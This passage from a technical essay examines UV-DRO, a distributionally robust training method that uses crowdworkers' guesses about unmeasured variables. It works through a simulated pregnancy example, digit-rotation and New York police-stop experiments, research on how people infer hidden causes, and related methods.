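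A shift in $c$ removes this advantage, as the heart-disease example showed. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive how the best prediction from $x$ depends on the prevalence of a hidden group, if everything else about its members stays the same:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_c p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c)\; p_{\text{train}}(c \mid x)\; \frac{p_{\text{test}}(c)}{p_{\text{train}}(c)}.$$

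The last factor differs between places of use, so any single model is a compromise. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues avoid this by estimating the factor from the new population's unlabelled examples and adapting the model. Srivastava and colleagues assume they have no data from the new population, so they must choose one model in advance.

Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show the trade-off in a linear example in which smoking or social position, $A$, affects both current health $X$ and later health $Y$. If $X = \beta_X A$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y = bX + \beta_Y A$ plus noise, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is

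$$b + \frac{\beta_X \beta_Y \operatorname{Var}(A)}{\beta_X^2 \operatorname{Var}(A) + \sigma^2}.$$

If $A$ is the same for everyone, this coefficient equals the direct effect $b$. As $A$ varies more, it approaches $b + \beta_Y/\beta_X$. The right coefficient therefore depends on how much $A$ varies.

Like UV-DRO, their method uses stand-ins for $A$ only during training. It penalises prediction errors that the stand-ins can explain, and a parameter λ sets how large a shift to guard against. Compared with ordinary least squares, such a penalty improves predictions under large shifts and worsens them under small ones.

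Noise in the stand-in weakens the protection. If $A$ has variance 1 and is measured without noise, the method protects against shifts in which the mean square of $A$ is at most $1 + \lambda$. If only a fraction ρ of the measurement's variance comes from $A$, the limit falls to $1 + \lambda\rho$. At λ = 3 and ρ = 0.5, it is 2.5 instead of 4. Oberst and colleagues prove that ρ generally cannot be determined from the data when there is only one stand-in, but that two sufficiently different ones restore the full guarantee. This result covers only linear models, but guesses at $c$ are likely to be noisy too.

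### The simulated pregnancy task

Srivastava and colleagues first tested UV-DRO on simulated patients who may lie to their doctor. Doctors need to know about pregnancy before they prescribe certain drugs, such as the acne treatment Accutane, and adolescents are more likely than adults to lie about sexual activity. The model predicts pregnancy, $y$, from the symptoms a patient reports, $x_1$, and a clinical measurement, $x_2$:

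$$x_1 = c\,y, \qquad x_2 = y + \text{noise}.$$

The unmeasured variable $c$ is 1 for honest patients and −1 for liars, who report the opposite of the truth. For simplicity, $y$ is a normally distributed number with mean zero instead of a yes or no.

The variable $c$ matters because the reported symptoms are a collider, $c \to x_1 \leftarrow y$. It is not a confounder, since lying has no effect on pregnancy here. The share of liars alone gives no information about how many patients are pregnant, but the model conditions on $x_1$, which opens a path from the selector through $c$ to the label. Including $c$ among the known variables blocks this path.

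The task is simple enough to solve exactly for linear models. The figures that follow are calculations from its definition, not results from the paper, and they take the stated values of 2 for $y$ and 4 for the noise as variances. Let $q$ be the share of liars in the training data and $m = 1 - 2q$. The averages of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are 2 and 6, those of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1y$ are both $2m$, and that of $x_2y$ is 2. The ERM weights therefore satisfy

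$$b_1 + m b_2 = m, \qquad m b_1 + 3 b_2 = 1,$$

which gives

$$b_1 = \frac{2m}{3 - m^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{1 - m^2}{3 - m^2}.$$

The table shows these weights and the mean squared errors for several training populations.

| Liars in training | Weight on reports, $b_1$ | Weight on measurement, $b_2$ | Error in training | Error when 80% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 4.85 |
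| 20% | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 2.62 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 80% | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When trained on data with 5% liars, ERM relies almost entirely on the reports. Its error is 0.05 for honest patients and 6.05 for liars. If 80% of patients lie, its overall error is 4.85, compared with 2 for always predicting zero.

The best model that uses only the clinical measurement multiplies it by one third. Its error is 1.33 however many patients lie. No linear model has a lower worst-case error over all possible shares of liars, because any weight on the reports helps one group and harms the other. But if the share of liars stays at 5%, this model's error is almost four times ERM's.

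A designer with unlabelled records from the new patients could do better. The average of $x_1x_2$ is 1.8 when 5% of patients lie and −1.2 when 80% do, so the designer can infer the share of liars from it without labels. When 80% lie, the best linear model gives the reports a negative weight and has an error of 0.97.

The choice of α also matters here. If 5% of the original population are liars, a subpopulation of share α = 0.2 can contain at most 25% liars. If only the share of liars can shift, the robust weights are then 0.36 on the reports and 0.27 on the measurement. With these weights, the error at 80% liars is 2.25, which is still worse than predicting zero. The weight on the reports falls to zero only when α is 0.1 or less.

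In the paper's own experiment, Srivastava and colleagues generated 1,000 patients at each of nine training rates of lying, from 5% to 80%, and always tested at 80%. They set α to 0.2 and drew $c$ from its true distribution given the features and the label. Their graphs show that UV-DRO put more relative weight on the clinical measurement than ERM did, and that its test error was lower and stable across a wide range of training rates. When they drew $c$ from the features alone, robustness did not improve, as the theory predicts. The gain over ERM must come mainly from training populations in which most patients are honest, since ERM already gives the reports no weight when trained on 50% liars and is the best linear model when trained on 80%.

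The experiment supports the claim about the label, but it cannot show that UV-DRO improves on joint DRO. Since $y = c\,x_1$, the features and $c$ together determine the label exactly. The two uncertainty sets are therefore the same, and the paper does not include joint DRO in this comparison.

Its success also seems to depend on the estimator being more conservative than the stated objective. With 5% liars and α = 0.2, the average of the worst fifth of squared errors is about 1.6 for ERM's weights but 4.3 for the clinical measurement alone, because measurement noise produces large errors too. ERM's weights therefore score better on the stated objective. They score worse on the 2-norm bound that the estimator approximates, at about 11.7 against 8.7 for the measurement alone, although weights between the two do better still. As in marginal DRO, this bound covers subpopulations down to a share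 of α², here 4%. The test population corresponds to a share of 6.25%, so the bound covers it even though the stated set does not.

The simulation also makes $c$ unusually easy to obtain, because anyone who knows a patient's label and reported symptoms can tell with certainty whether the patient lied. By contrast, an annotator who sees that a thin patient has heart disease can only guess that the patient smokes.

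## Asking crowdworkers what the data leave out

Srivastava and colleagues collect guesses about $c$ from workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sees a training example and its label, then answers an open question about what might explain them. The answer is the elicited variable, $\bar c$, which replaces $c$ in training. Because workers answer in their own words, the designer doesn't have to list candidate variables in advance, which would require already knowing most of what the data leave out.

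### From a question to a distance

The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, workers saw 4,000 images of handwritten digits, some of which the researchers had turned upside down or partly covered. The question was "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" One worker, shown an image with the label 6, answered "rotated 180 degrees". The worker needed the label because an upside-down 6 looks like an ordinary 9.

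The second task used 2,000 records of street stops by New York police. The label is whether the stop ended in an arrest, and the unmeasured variable is the borough. Workers read the person's race and gender, the officer's reasons for the stop, and the outcome. They then answered "What factors do you think led to the individual being stopped" and arrested, or not arrested. One worker wrote "he was involved with drug dealing" about a white man whom the police had arrested. Another wrote "because the person reporting him was racist" about a Black man whom the police had let go.

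The researchers did not tell workers on the digit task which variables might be involved, but the wording of the question was still a strong hint because it presupposes that something happened to the image. The police question contains no such hint, and the researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would answer with the borough.

The program Sent2Vec then converts each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The researchers collected two answers for every example and averaged the distances. This average replaces $\|c_i - c_j\|$ in the UV-DRO objective. Training uses only the distances, so nobody has to sort or interpret the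 answers.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to reduce noise in three ways. They had each worker annotate many examples, so that someone who writes "turn" instead of "rotate" would at least do so consistently. They chose Sent2Vec because earlier work had found that its distances correlate with similarity of meaning. They also averaged over repeated answers.

With the first choice, two police stops may look alike only because the same person described them. Averaging has a drawback too, because it doesn't remove differences in wording. Suppose half the workers call a rotated image "upside down" and half call it "rotated", and the two phrases are 0.4 apart. The average distance between two such images then approaches 0.2 instead of 0 as the researchers collect more answers.

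For the digits, the distances still matched the true transformations closely. Workers did confuse rotated and untouched 8s, which look the same either way up, but this should do little harm because the model cannot distinguish them either.

### How wrong guesses affect the trained model

A sentence and an angle of rotation lie in different spaces, so it is not obvious what it means for them to be close. Srivastava and colleagues relate the two spaces with a function $f$ that turns true values into sentences and a function $g$ that turns sentences back into true values. These functions must exist, but nobody needs to know what they are. The constant $K_f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ stretches any distance, and $K_g$ is the same for $g$.

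Let $R_L(\theta)$ be the worst-case risk that the UV-DRO estimator approximates when it has the true $c$, and let $\bar\theta^*$ be the model that minimises the same quantity computed with the elicited answers. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, Proposition 2 of the paper gives

$$R_L(\bar\theta^*) - \inf_\theta R_L(\theta) \;\le\; (K_f K_g - 1)\,\inf_\theta R_L(\theta) \;+\; \frac{LM}{\alpha}\,\big(K_g A_f + A_g\big).$$

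The left-hand side is the price of using guesses: how much worse the trained model is, on the true worst case, than the best model available. The two errors on the right are

$$A_f = \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\bar c \mid x,y\,;\; f(c) \mid x,y)\big], \qquad A_g = \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(c \mid x,y\,;\; g(\bar c) \mid x,y)\big].$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

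The first term on the right measures distortion. It is zero if distances between sentences track distances between true values exactly. If $f$ doubles some distances while $g$ leaves others as they are, $K_f K_g$ is 2, and the model's worst-case risk could be twice the best achievable even if every guess were perfect. (The proof needs both constants to be at least 1, although the proposition as stated allows any. With smaller constants, the formula could put the worst-case risk of a noisy task at zero.)

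The additive term accounts for wrong or missing guesses, and its factors come from the estimator. Attention can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so an error in $\bar c$ shifts an example's attention by at most $L$ times the size of the error. That attention multiplies a loss of at most $M$, and the whole objective is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. The proof applies this reasoning twice, once to pass from the true variable to the answers and once to pass back. The factor $1/\alpha$ makes the guarantee weakest for small groups, where each wrong guess has a larger effect.

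The published experiments with crowdworkers used $L = 1$ and α = 0.2. Suppose that losses go up to 1, that there is no distortion, and that both Wasserstein errors are 0.1. The additive term is then

$$\frac{1 \times 1}{0.2}\,(0.1 + 0.1) = 1,$$

which is the largest possible loss, so the bound rules nothing out.

The invented heart-disease figures show how large an error of 0.1 is. Among the 1,000 patients who are not obese, 40 of the 85 ill ones smoke, as do 60 of the 915 healthy ones. Suppose smokers and non-smokers are one unit apart. If annotators write "non-smoker" for everybody, they misdescribe 100 of the 1,000 patients, and both errors are 0.1. If they write "smoker" for every ill patient and "non-smoker" for every healthy one, the counts are off by 45 among the ill and 60 among the healthy, and both errors are 0.105. The first set of answers reduces UV-DRO to marginal DRO, and the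 second turns it into joint DRO. At α = 0.1, the predicted risk is 8.5% with the first set and 50% with the second, compared with 40% with the true smoking status.

An error of 0.1 is therefore a complete failure in this example, so we shouldn't expect any bound to be very useful there. But the guarantee is barely more useful when the answers are much more accurate. A model that predicts 50% for everyone has a squared loss of 0.25 on every population, so a guarantee is useless unless its additive term is below 0.25. At α = 0.2, that requires both errors to be under 0.025, or 25 patients in 1,000, when only 100 of the 1,000 smoke.

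Other features of the real tasks loosen the bound further. The experiments trained classifiers on the log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), which has no upper limit. One example whose correct label gets a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, which would triple the additive term. Differences in wording also count as errors. If workers always identify the right cause but describe it with two equally common phrases that are 0.4 apart, $f$ can return only one of them. $A_f$ is then 0.2, and the additive term is again 1 even if $A_g$ is zero.

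The method may still work, since an upper bound can lie far above the actual error. But a designer cannot use the proposition to judge whether a particular set of answers is good enough.

### Answers with the right frequencies

The proposition is more useful as a description of what annotators have to do, which is to give answers that vary with the features and label as the true variable does. Both $A_f$ and $A_g$ compare distributions among examples with the same features and label, so each kind of answer only has to appear as often among those examples as the true value it stands for. Annotators need not name the true variable or be right about individuals. For example, "works nights" would serve as well as "smokes" if annotators wrote it for 47% of the thin patients who are ill and 6.6% of those who are well.

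Even this is hard to achieve, because workers are prompted to write what they think happened, which is a best guess rather than a random draw. If smoking is the first explanation that comes to mind for a thin patient with heart disease, workers may describe all 85 ill patients as smokers, and the answers will then reveal the label completely. Collecting answers from several people helps only if they disagree in roughly the right proportions.

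Srivastava and colleagues checked whether the police answers contained information about the borough. A classifier given only the recorded features identified the borough correctly in 61.3% of test cases. Adding the words of the answers raised this to 64.8%, which the researchers take as confirmation that the answers help. However, adding the arrest label instead raised it to 65.9%, and the workers had seen that label. The words that pointed to Brooklyn included "racist" and "discrimination", but also "cleared" and "unrelated", while "weapon", "armed" and "gang" pointed to Manhattan. Many of these words suggest how the stop ended, so some or all of the gain could come from answers that restate the label. A classifier given the features, the label and the answers together would have shown whether the answers add anything beyond the label, but the paper does not include one.

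### How well people guess hidden causes

Srivastava and colleagues support their approach by citing research on how infants and preschool children infer causes they cannot see. According to *Inferring Unseen Causes*, people infer a cause from its effect by combining general principles, such as that causes come before effects, with what they already know about the particular relation. Infants may have the general principles, but a worker judging a police stop or a medical record also needs to know about the particular relation.

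Crowdworkers have some of the causal knowledge that the data leave out. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Efficient Crowd Exploration of Large Networks*, asked 726 Mechanical Turk workers whether one thing causes another, and collected about 50 answers for each pair. Of 85 pairs with an established causal link, the majority called 80% causal. The researchers then shuffled the terms to create mostly unrelated pairs, and the majority still called 40% of those causal. Some of the shuffled pairs may be related, because the terms came from a narrow range of subjects, but the workers still seem to have been too ready to see a cause.

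Salim, Hoque and Mueller (2024), in *Belief Miner*, compared workers with climate experts. Each of 101 workers built five causal links from a list of climate variables. The number of votes for a link correlated at 0.63 with the experts' score for it, although most workers' own networks scored below 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The correlation probably overstates how well the workers matched the experts, because the researchers had used the experts' scores to flag suspicious submissions before reviewing them by hand. They rejected 31 of the original 132 workers for incomplete or fraudulent work, all of them among the 72 recruited through Mechanical Turk.

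In an earlier round of the same study, with 94 workers, the claim that increasing solar radiation causes higher temperatures and heatwaves got 95 votes. The claim is plausible, but solar radiation is not increasing. It got two to six times as much support as the true explanation, that fossil fuels lead to trapped heat, depending on how the researchers counted. Averaging over more workers would not remove an error that so many of them share.

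People seem less likely to look for a hidden cause when a visible one is available. In an experiment reported in *How do Participants Interpret Trials from Individual Cells in a Causal Illusion* (Lovibond, Chow and Lee, 2023), 148 people played the part of a doctor and saw the results of 64 patients, some of whom had taken an invented drug. The drug had no effect, as three quarters of the patients recovered whether or not they took it. When the researchers asked in an open question why treated patients had recovered, 85 people named only the drug. When they asked why some treated patients had not recovered, 83 people suggested something unseen, such as a weak immune system. Most also named hidden causes, including strong immunity and milder illness, for patients who recovered without treatment.

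Elicited answers may therefore be most informative about surprising examples. Annotators may look for another cause when a thin patient has heart disease, but obesity seems to explain the disease in an obese patient, so they may never mark obese smokers as smokers. The answers about the police records fit this pattern. The arrested man's record already stated that he appeared to be involved in drug activity, and the worker repeated this, adding nothing to the recorded features.

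*Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports more encouraging results. In three studies, one with medical professionals, people overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect, but not from effect to cause. Both UV-DRO prompts require reasoning from effect to cause. But so did the question about the drug, and more than half of the people who answered it still mentioned nothing else. The results may differ because judging how likely a cause is takes a different kind of thought from writing down an explanation.

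The wording of the prompt could matter a great deal. In a second experiment, Lovibond and colleagues first had people choose a reason why untreated patients recovered, and then asked whether the same reason applied to treated patients. This time, 140 of 183 chose an answer that included the hidden cause. Part of the increase may come from offering the answer in a list. Still, *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated* concludes from two earlier studies that people take alternative causes into account when these are explicit, or specific and plausible. A UV-DRO prompt could therefore ask what, apart from the recorded features, might explain the label. Naming particular candidates would probably work even better, but it would bring back the list that free text was meant to avoid.

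Another bias is directly relevant to the police task, where the missing variable is a place. People tend to explain events by the nature of the things involved and neglect their surroundings. In *The influence of an inherence heuristic on scientific explanation*, Horne and Cimpian (2015) gave people short accounts of experiments with unexpected results. The accounts mentioned outside factors, such as high altitude or an unusual location, but no inner property that could explain the result. People still mostly explained the results by inner properties. A worker with the same habit would attribute an arrest to the person stopped rather than to how the police work in that borough.

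Experts may be less prone to the inherence bias. *Expertise mitigates the inherence bias in everyday explanations* (Kobas, Tworek and Cimpian, 2023) found less of it among people who reported knowing more about a subject, in two studies with 391 participants. Participants rated their own expertise, and the correlation does not show that learning more would reduce the bias. General scientific training does not seem to be enough. *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation* (Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian, 2025) found the bias in 275 practising scientists, as well as in 1,673 lay adults and children, when they explained unfamiliar phenomena. For medical records, these findings favour annotators who know the disease.

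Pooling many people's judgements is the usual remedy for individual mistakes. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*. They asked 20 people about cause and effect in a small network of lung diseases, symptoms and risk factors, and found that both the answers and people's confidence in them varied widely between people and between pairs of variables. The researchers propose estimating each contributor's reliability and weighting the answers accordingly, whereas UV-DRO gives its two answers per example equal weight.

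Pooling answers this way would not remove stereotypes that annotators share. Suppose annotators attribute heart disease to smoking in thin men and to stress in thin women, whatever the facts. Their answers would depend on the patient's sex, which the data may already record, and would add no information about who smokes. The answers about police stops could have the same problem, since workers saw each person's race before they wrote. UV-DRO would use the distances whether an answer that blames racism reflects something real about policing in Brooklyn or is what people write whenever they read that police stopped a Black man and let him go.

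### Rewriting the examples instead

Crowdworkers can also revise the data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers to revise a text to fit a different label. One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis.

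In the original examples, the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A network given the hypothesis without the premise was 69% accurate on the standard test. When workers revise a premise, the same hypothesis appears twice with different labels, so the hypothesis alone no longer gives the answer. Retraining the network on the original and revised pairs together lowered its accuracy to 44%.

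The table shows the accuracy of models that saw both sentences.

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on revised pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 pairs, about four fifths of them revised | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

With the same amount of training data, including revised pairs raised accuracy on revised test pairs by 11.7 points and lowered it on original test pairs by 4.3. On revised pairs, training on the small mixed set also gave higher accuracy than training on 60 times as many original examples. But the revised test pairs were produced by the same kind of rewriting as the revised training pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning how workers edit sentences. These results therefore don't establish that a model will be accurate on text from a new source.

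Srivastava and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, because rewriting concerns variables in the model's input. Rewriting works for a pair of sentences, which contains nearly everything that determines the label, but the heart-disease data record only obesity. A worker asked to turn an obese patient with heart disease into a healthy one could change only the patient's weight. The resulting example of a thin, healthy patient would make the model rely even more on obesity, the one feature that misleads it in the clinic.

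## What the crowdsourcing experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues trained models on both annotated tasks, the digits and the police stops. For each task, they first gave UV-DRO the true value of the missing variable, to see how much it could gain from perfect information, and then replaced the true values with the crowdworkers' answers. They compared the results with ERM, marginal DRO and the chi-square version of joint DRO. Every model was a logistic regression.

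### Upside-down digits

In the runs with the true variable, all the test images were upside down, as were between 5% and 60% of the training images. UV-DRO helped most when upside-down images were rare in training. At 5%, it was 15 percentage points more accurate than the other methods, and it kept some advantage until the share reached 60%.

For the runs with crowdworkers' answers, the researchers rotated about 10% of the 4,000 training images, covered part of each image in another 10% and left the rest unchanged. They again tested only on rotated images. The table gives the accuracy on this task and on the police stops.

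| Method | Rotated digits (%) | Brooklyn police stops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43 | 60.5 |
| Joint and marginal DRO | 41–43 | no gain over ERM |
| UV-DRO, answers shuffled at random | 42 | no gain over ERM |
| UV-DRO, crowdworkers' answers | 48 | 62 |
| UV-DRO, true variable | 52 | about 64 |

On the digits, the answers closed a little over half of the gap between ERM and UV-DRO with the true variable. To check where the gain came from, a shuffled run used the same method and answers but assigned the answers to the wrong images, and the gain disappeared. This fits the theory, in which a variable unrelated to the features and the label adds nothing to marginal DRO.

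The missing variable only partly explains why all these accuracies are low. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so no model can classify both digits correctly in both the training and test populations. But 6s and 9s make up only about a fifth of the digits, so a model that got them all wrong but recognised all the other digits either way up would still score about 80% on the rotated images. Most of the remaining error probably comes from the linear classifier, which must use the same set of pixel weights for a digit in both orientations. Even the 43% is less impressive than it seems, because 0s, 1s and 8s look much the same upside down and make up about three tenths of the data.

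The digits are closer to the bird photographs than to the heart-disease example, because the rotation is usually visible in the image and a more flexible model with enough rotated examples could learn to handle it. The workers' answers may have helped mainly by providing a better measure of similarity than pixels do. Two upside-down images of different digits have little in common pixel by pixel, but workers describe both as "rotated".

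### Police stops in Brooklyn

In the police task, the model uses the officer's recorded reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements", to predict whether the stop ended in an arrest. The records cover 2003 to 2014. The shift is a real difference between places, since most of the training stops were in Manhattan and all the test stops were in Brooklyn.

With the true borough, UV-DRO was just under 4 points more accurate than ERM for most of the training mixtures, which contained between 10% and 60% Brooklyn stops. Joint and marginal DRO did worse than ERM. The run with crowdworkers' answers used 2,000 training stops, a fifth of them from Brooklyn. In that run, UV-DRO's accuracy was 62%, against 60.5% for ERM.

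The 62% accuracy is hard to judge because Srivastava and colleagues do not state what share of their examples were arrests. Only a small minority of New York's stops led to an arrest, so on the raw records a rule that never predicted one would be right far more than 62% of the time. The researchers presumably balanced the two outcomes, in which case guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% on the digits and 1.5–5% on the police stops. The lower figure in each range matches the gain from crowdworkers' answers, while the higher one seems to come from runs with the true variable, which the designer is assumed not to have.

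### Partial shuffling, sampling error and tuning

The researchers also shuffled 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the answers. On both tasks, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the shuffled share rose. The $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect straight line, was 0.89 for the digits and 0.91 for the police stops.

The steady decline is the best evidence that the answers mattered, because a trend over several runs is less likely to be luck than a single comparison. It also suggests that the method tolerates considerable noise. If the line for the digits runs from 48% with no shuffling to 42% with full shuffling, UV-DRO would stay ahead of ERM until about five sixths of the answers were misplaced. The theoretical guarantee, however, can become useless when only a few per cent of the answers are wrong.

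However, partial shuffling does not show how much the results would vary with a new sample of stops, since each run reuses the same data. Srivastava and colleagues give no error intervals in their text, nor the size of their test sets. If ERM and UV-DRO disagreed on a tenth of the test stops, a gap of 1.5 points would exceed two standard errors only with at least about 1,800 test stops. This calculation also ignores variation from the choice of training sample, which contained only about 400 stops from Brooklyn. The 5-point gain on the digits is much more reliable. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the images, about 320 test images would be enough for the gain to exceed two standard errors.

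The tuning may also have favoured UV-DRO. The researchers held out 20% of the data to choose settings, but do not say whether these examples came from the training mixture or the shifted population. If they were rotated digits and Brooklyn stops, the researchers chose the settings using labelled examples from the population that the designer is supposed to know nothing about. ERM could have benefited from the same examples, but UV-DRO has more settings to adjust.

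Both tasks used α = 0.2, which is the share of Brooklyn stops in the police data. A designer who did not know that the borough mattered would have no reason to choose that value. In the digits task, rotated images made up only 10% of the data. The estimator could still protect them because, as in the pregnancy simulation, its bound extends to subpopulations as small as α², or 4%.

The two methods also differed in regularisation, a penalty on large weights. On the police stops, the best penalty was 0 for ERM and 50 for UV-DRO. If the shuffled runs used the same penalty as UV-DRO, they make it unlikely that the penalty alone explains the gain.

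The accuracies also cover only the shifted populations. Robust training usually somewhat reduces accuracy on the original population, and a designer would want to know how many upright digits or Manhattan stops the model got wrong as a result.

### Whether the answers only restate the outcome

Adding the crowdsourced answers to the features improved predictions of the borough about three quarters as much as adding the arrest label did. One would expect this if the answers were only an imperfect copy of the label, so the location check cannot show whether they contained any other information.

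No version of this check could show that workers knew where a particular stop took place, because they saw only the record and the outcome, and their answers cannot add information about the location to those two. The record included the person's race and gender, which the model's features leave out, so some of the improvement may come from those. The check also does not directly measure whether the answers group stops roughly as the borough would, which is what UV-DRO needs.

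Adding the arrest label improved predictions of the borough by 4.6 points. If arrests depended on the recorded reasons in the same way in both boroughs, the label would not improve predictions already based on those reasons. The shift between Manhattan and Brooklyn therefore does not appear to be a covariate shift in the recorded features, so the task poses the problem that UV-DRO addresses.

The weights of the words that pointed to Brooklyn are ambiguous. "Unrelated" has a weight of 1.68 and "cleared" 0.98, while "discrimination" has 1.22 and "racist" only 0.29.

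If the answers had revealed the outcome completely, UV-DRO would have become joint DRO. But joint DRO did not improve on ERM on either task, whereas UV-DRO with the answers did. So the answers probably did not reveal the outcome completely.

The workers' answers could still have been only a partial copy of the outcome. If workers restate the outcome only some of the time, UV-DRO falls between marginal and joint DRO, and a compromise can do better than either extreme. In Duchi and colleagues' simulation with a hidden confounder, an intermediate δ seemed to do better than both without any information about the confounder. Randomly shuffling the answers does not rule out partial copying as the explanation, because it breaks their link to the outcome along with every other link.

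A better control would shuffle the answers only among stops with the same outcome. If accuracy stayed at 62%, the explanations would have contributed nothing beyond the outcome. If it fell to ERM's level, they would have contributed something else, such as information about race or about which recorded reasons belong together. Srivastava and colleagues do not report such a test. The objection applies much less to the digit experiment, since "rotated 180 degrees" does not reveal which digit is in the image.

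Restating the answer can badly distort the score of a written explanation. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored explanations by how much they helped a language model answer true-or-false questions. On a simple version of this score, relevant facts collected by people got 0.121, while a sentence that merely stated the answer got 0.673. The researchers then identified the words that gave the answer away and trained the scoring model to ignore them. The facts now scored 0.115 and the bare answer 0.038. A similar filter on the police answers would show whether the remaining words still helped to predict the borough.

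### Explanations that name race

In one case, the police stopped a Black man and let him go. Both workers who annotated the stop blamed race, and one wrote that someone had called the police "likely because of his race". Srivastava and colleagues see such answers as evidence that workers can recover social factors missing from the data.

There is a reasonable argument for using them. The researchers cite earlier studies of the same programme, which found that police stopped racial minorities more often for less serious observations. A recorded reason such as "furtive movements" may therefore be weaker evidence of an offence in some stops than in others. People who know this could group together stops that the officers' reasons do not distinguish.

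But the workers did not witness the stops, and they may simply write "racist" whenever police stop and release a Black person. If so, the workers' beliefs about policing would lead training to guard against a population in which such stops are more common. Those beliefs may be right in general, but the experiment does not test them.

Using the answers also lets race influence the training of a model that does not take race as an input. Two stops can become neighbours because both answers mention racism, and this affects how much weight each recorded reason receives. The result might be fewer false predictions of arrest for Black people, or it might shift errors onto others. The researchers give no accuracy figures by race, so the effect is unknown.

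Robustness to location also does not correct the label. An arrest records a police decision, so a model that predicts arrests equally well in both boroughs may still reproduce biased decisions in both. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that workers' answers could also make models easier to interpret by highlighting unmeasured variables. For this dataset, that would be risky without independent evidence, because the answers show how workers explain arrests, not necessarily what caused them.

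### Replications and later work

There appears to be no published replication of either experiment, and no later study that applies UV-DRO with crowdworkers to a new task. The code and data are public, so a replication should need fairly few resources. The researchers do not explain how they scaled the features against the answers, so a replication would have to establish this. With pixel values from 0 to 1, two digit images are typically about 10 units apart, while unrelated sentences are about 1 unit apart, so without rescaling the answers would have contributed very little to the distances.

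Direct criticism is also scarce. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, class UV-DRO among methods that assume full information about the spurious correlation and add new training samples. Neither description fits, because the workers were not told what was missing and their answers only annotate existing examples. The paper's other objections are fair. Annotation is expensive, and people struggle to notice some patterns that models exploit, such as image texture.

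In the closest later method, researchers ask people about a model's mistakes instead of about individual examples. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 26 people without machine-learning expertise some images that a classifier had got right and some that it had got wrong. Participants completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". A model that matches text to images then divided the training images of the class concerned by whether they fitted the description. The researchers retrained the classifier's last layer to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses.

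On average, this took participants under three minutes per dataset. The table gives percentage accuracy on the bird photographs and on CelebA, where the task is again to recognise blond hair. Group DRO, in the last row, uses labelled groups.

| Method in Lee and colleagues | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
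| ERM with equal weight on each class | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Participants' descriptions | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 93.2 |
| Group DRO | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

The descriptions helped a great deal on CelebA, where many participants wrote "men", the group that the classifier was getting wrong. On the bird dataset, worst-group accuracy rose by 6 points while average accuracy fell by 12. These figures also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they average each participant's best description, which Lee and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy. Measuring that accuracy requires the group labels that the method is supposed to replace.

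Here too, some participants restated the label, describing the class itself instead of what confused the model. Unlike UV-DRO, the method can only find groups that are visible in the image, so it would not help find smokers in a table that records only obesity.

Language models could do the crowdworkers' task. *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) tested them at suggesting variables missing from a causal graph and found them promising, especially for variables that lie between a cause and its effect. In *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025), a language model uses each person's features, treatment and outcome to suggest a likely confounder, and also estimates its value for everyone. The method is meant for estimating treatment effects, but the model's task is almost the same as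 the crowdworkers'.

When the researchers prompted the model for values directly, it assigned many people the same or similar ones. They therefore prompted it for a probability distribution for each person and drew the value at random from that distribution. Sampling this way is closer to what UV-DRO requires than using a worker's single best guess.

The invented confounders may still restate the outcome. In the researchers' example, the language model infers patients' income from their scans, surgery and recovery, and treats a poor outcome as a sign of low income. The method checks whether the confounders are sufficient by testing whether treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given those confounders. But half of those outcomes are the language model's guesses about what would have happened under the other treatment, so a mistaken assumption about the patients could affect both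 the confounder and the test of it.

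## Finding groups without crowdworkers

Annotators cost money and may only restate the label, so many researchers have looked for hidden groups without them. A model's own mistakes are the cheapest source. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation tends to misclassify examples where the correlation fails, so its errors roughly indicate the groups on which it performs poorly.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

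Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this idea into a simple algorithm:

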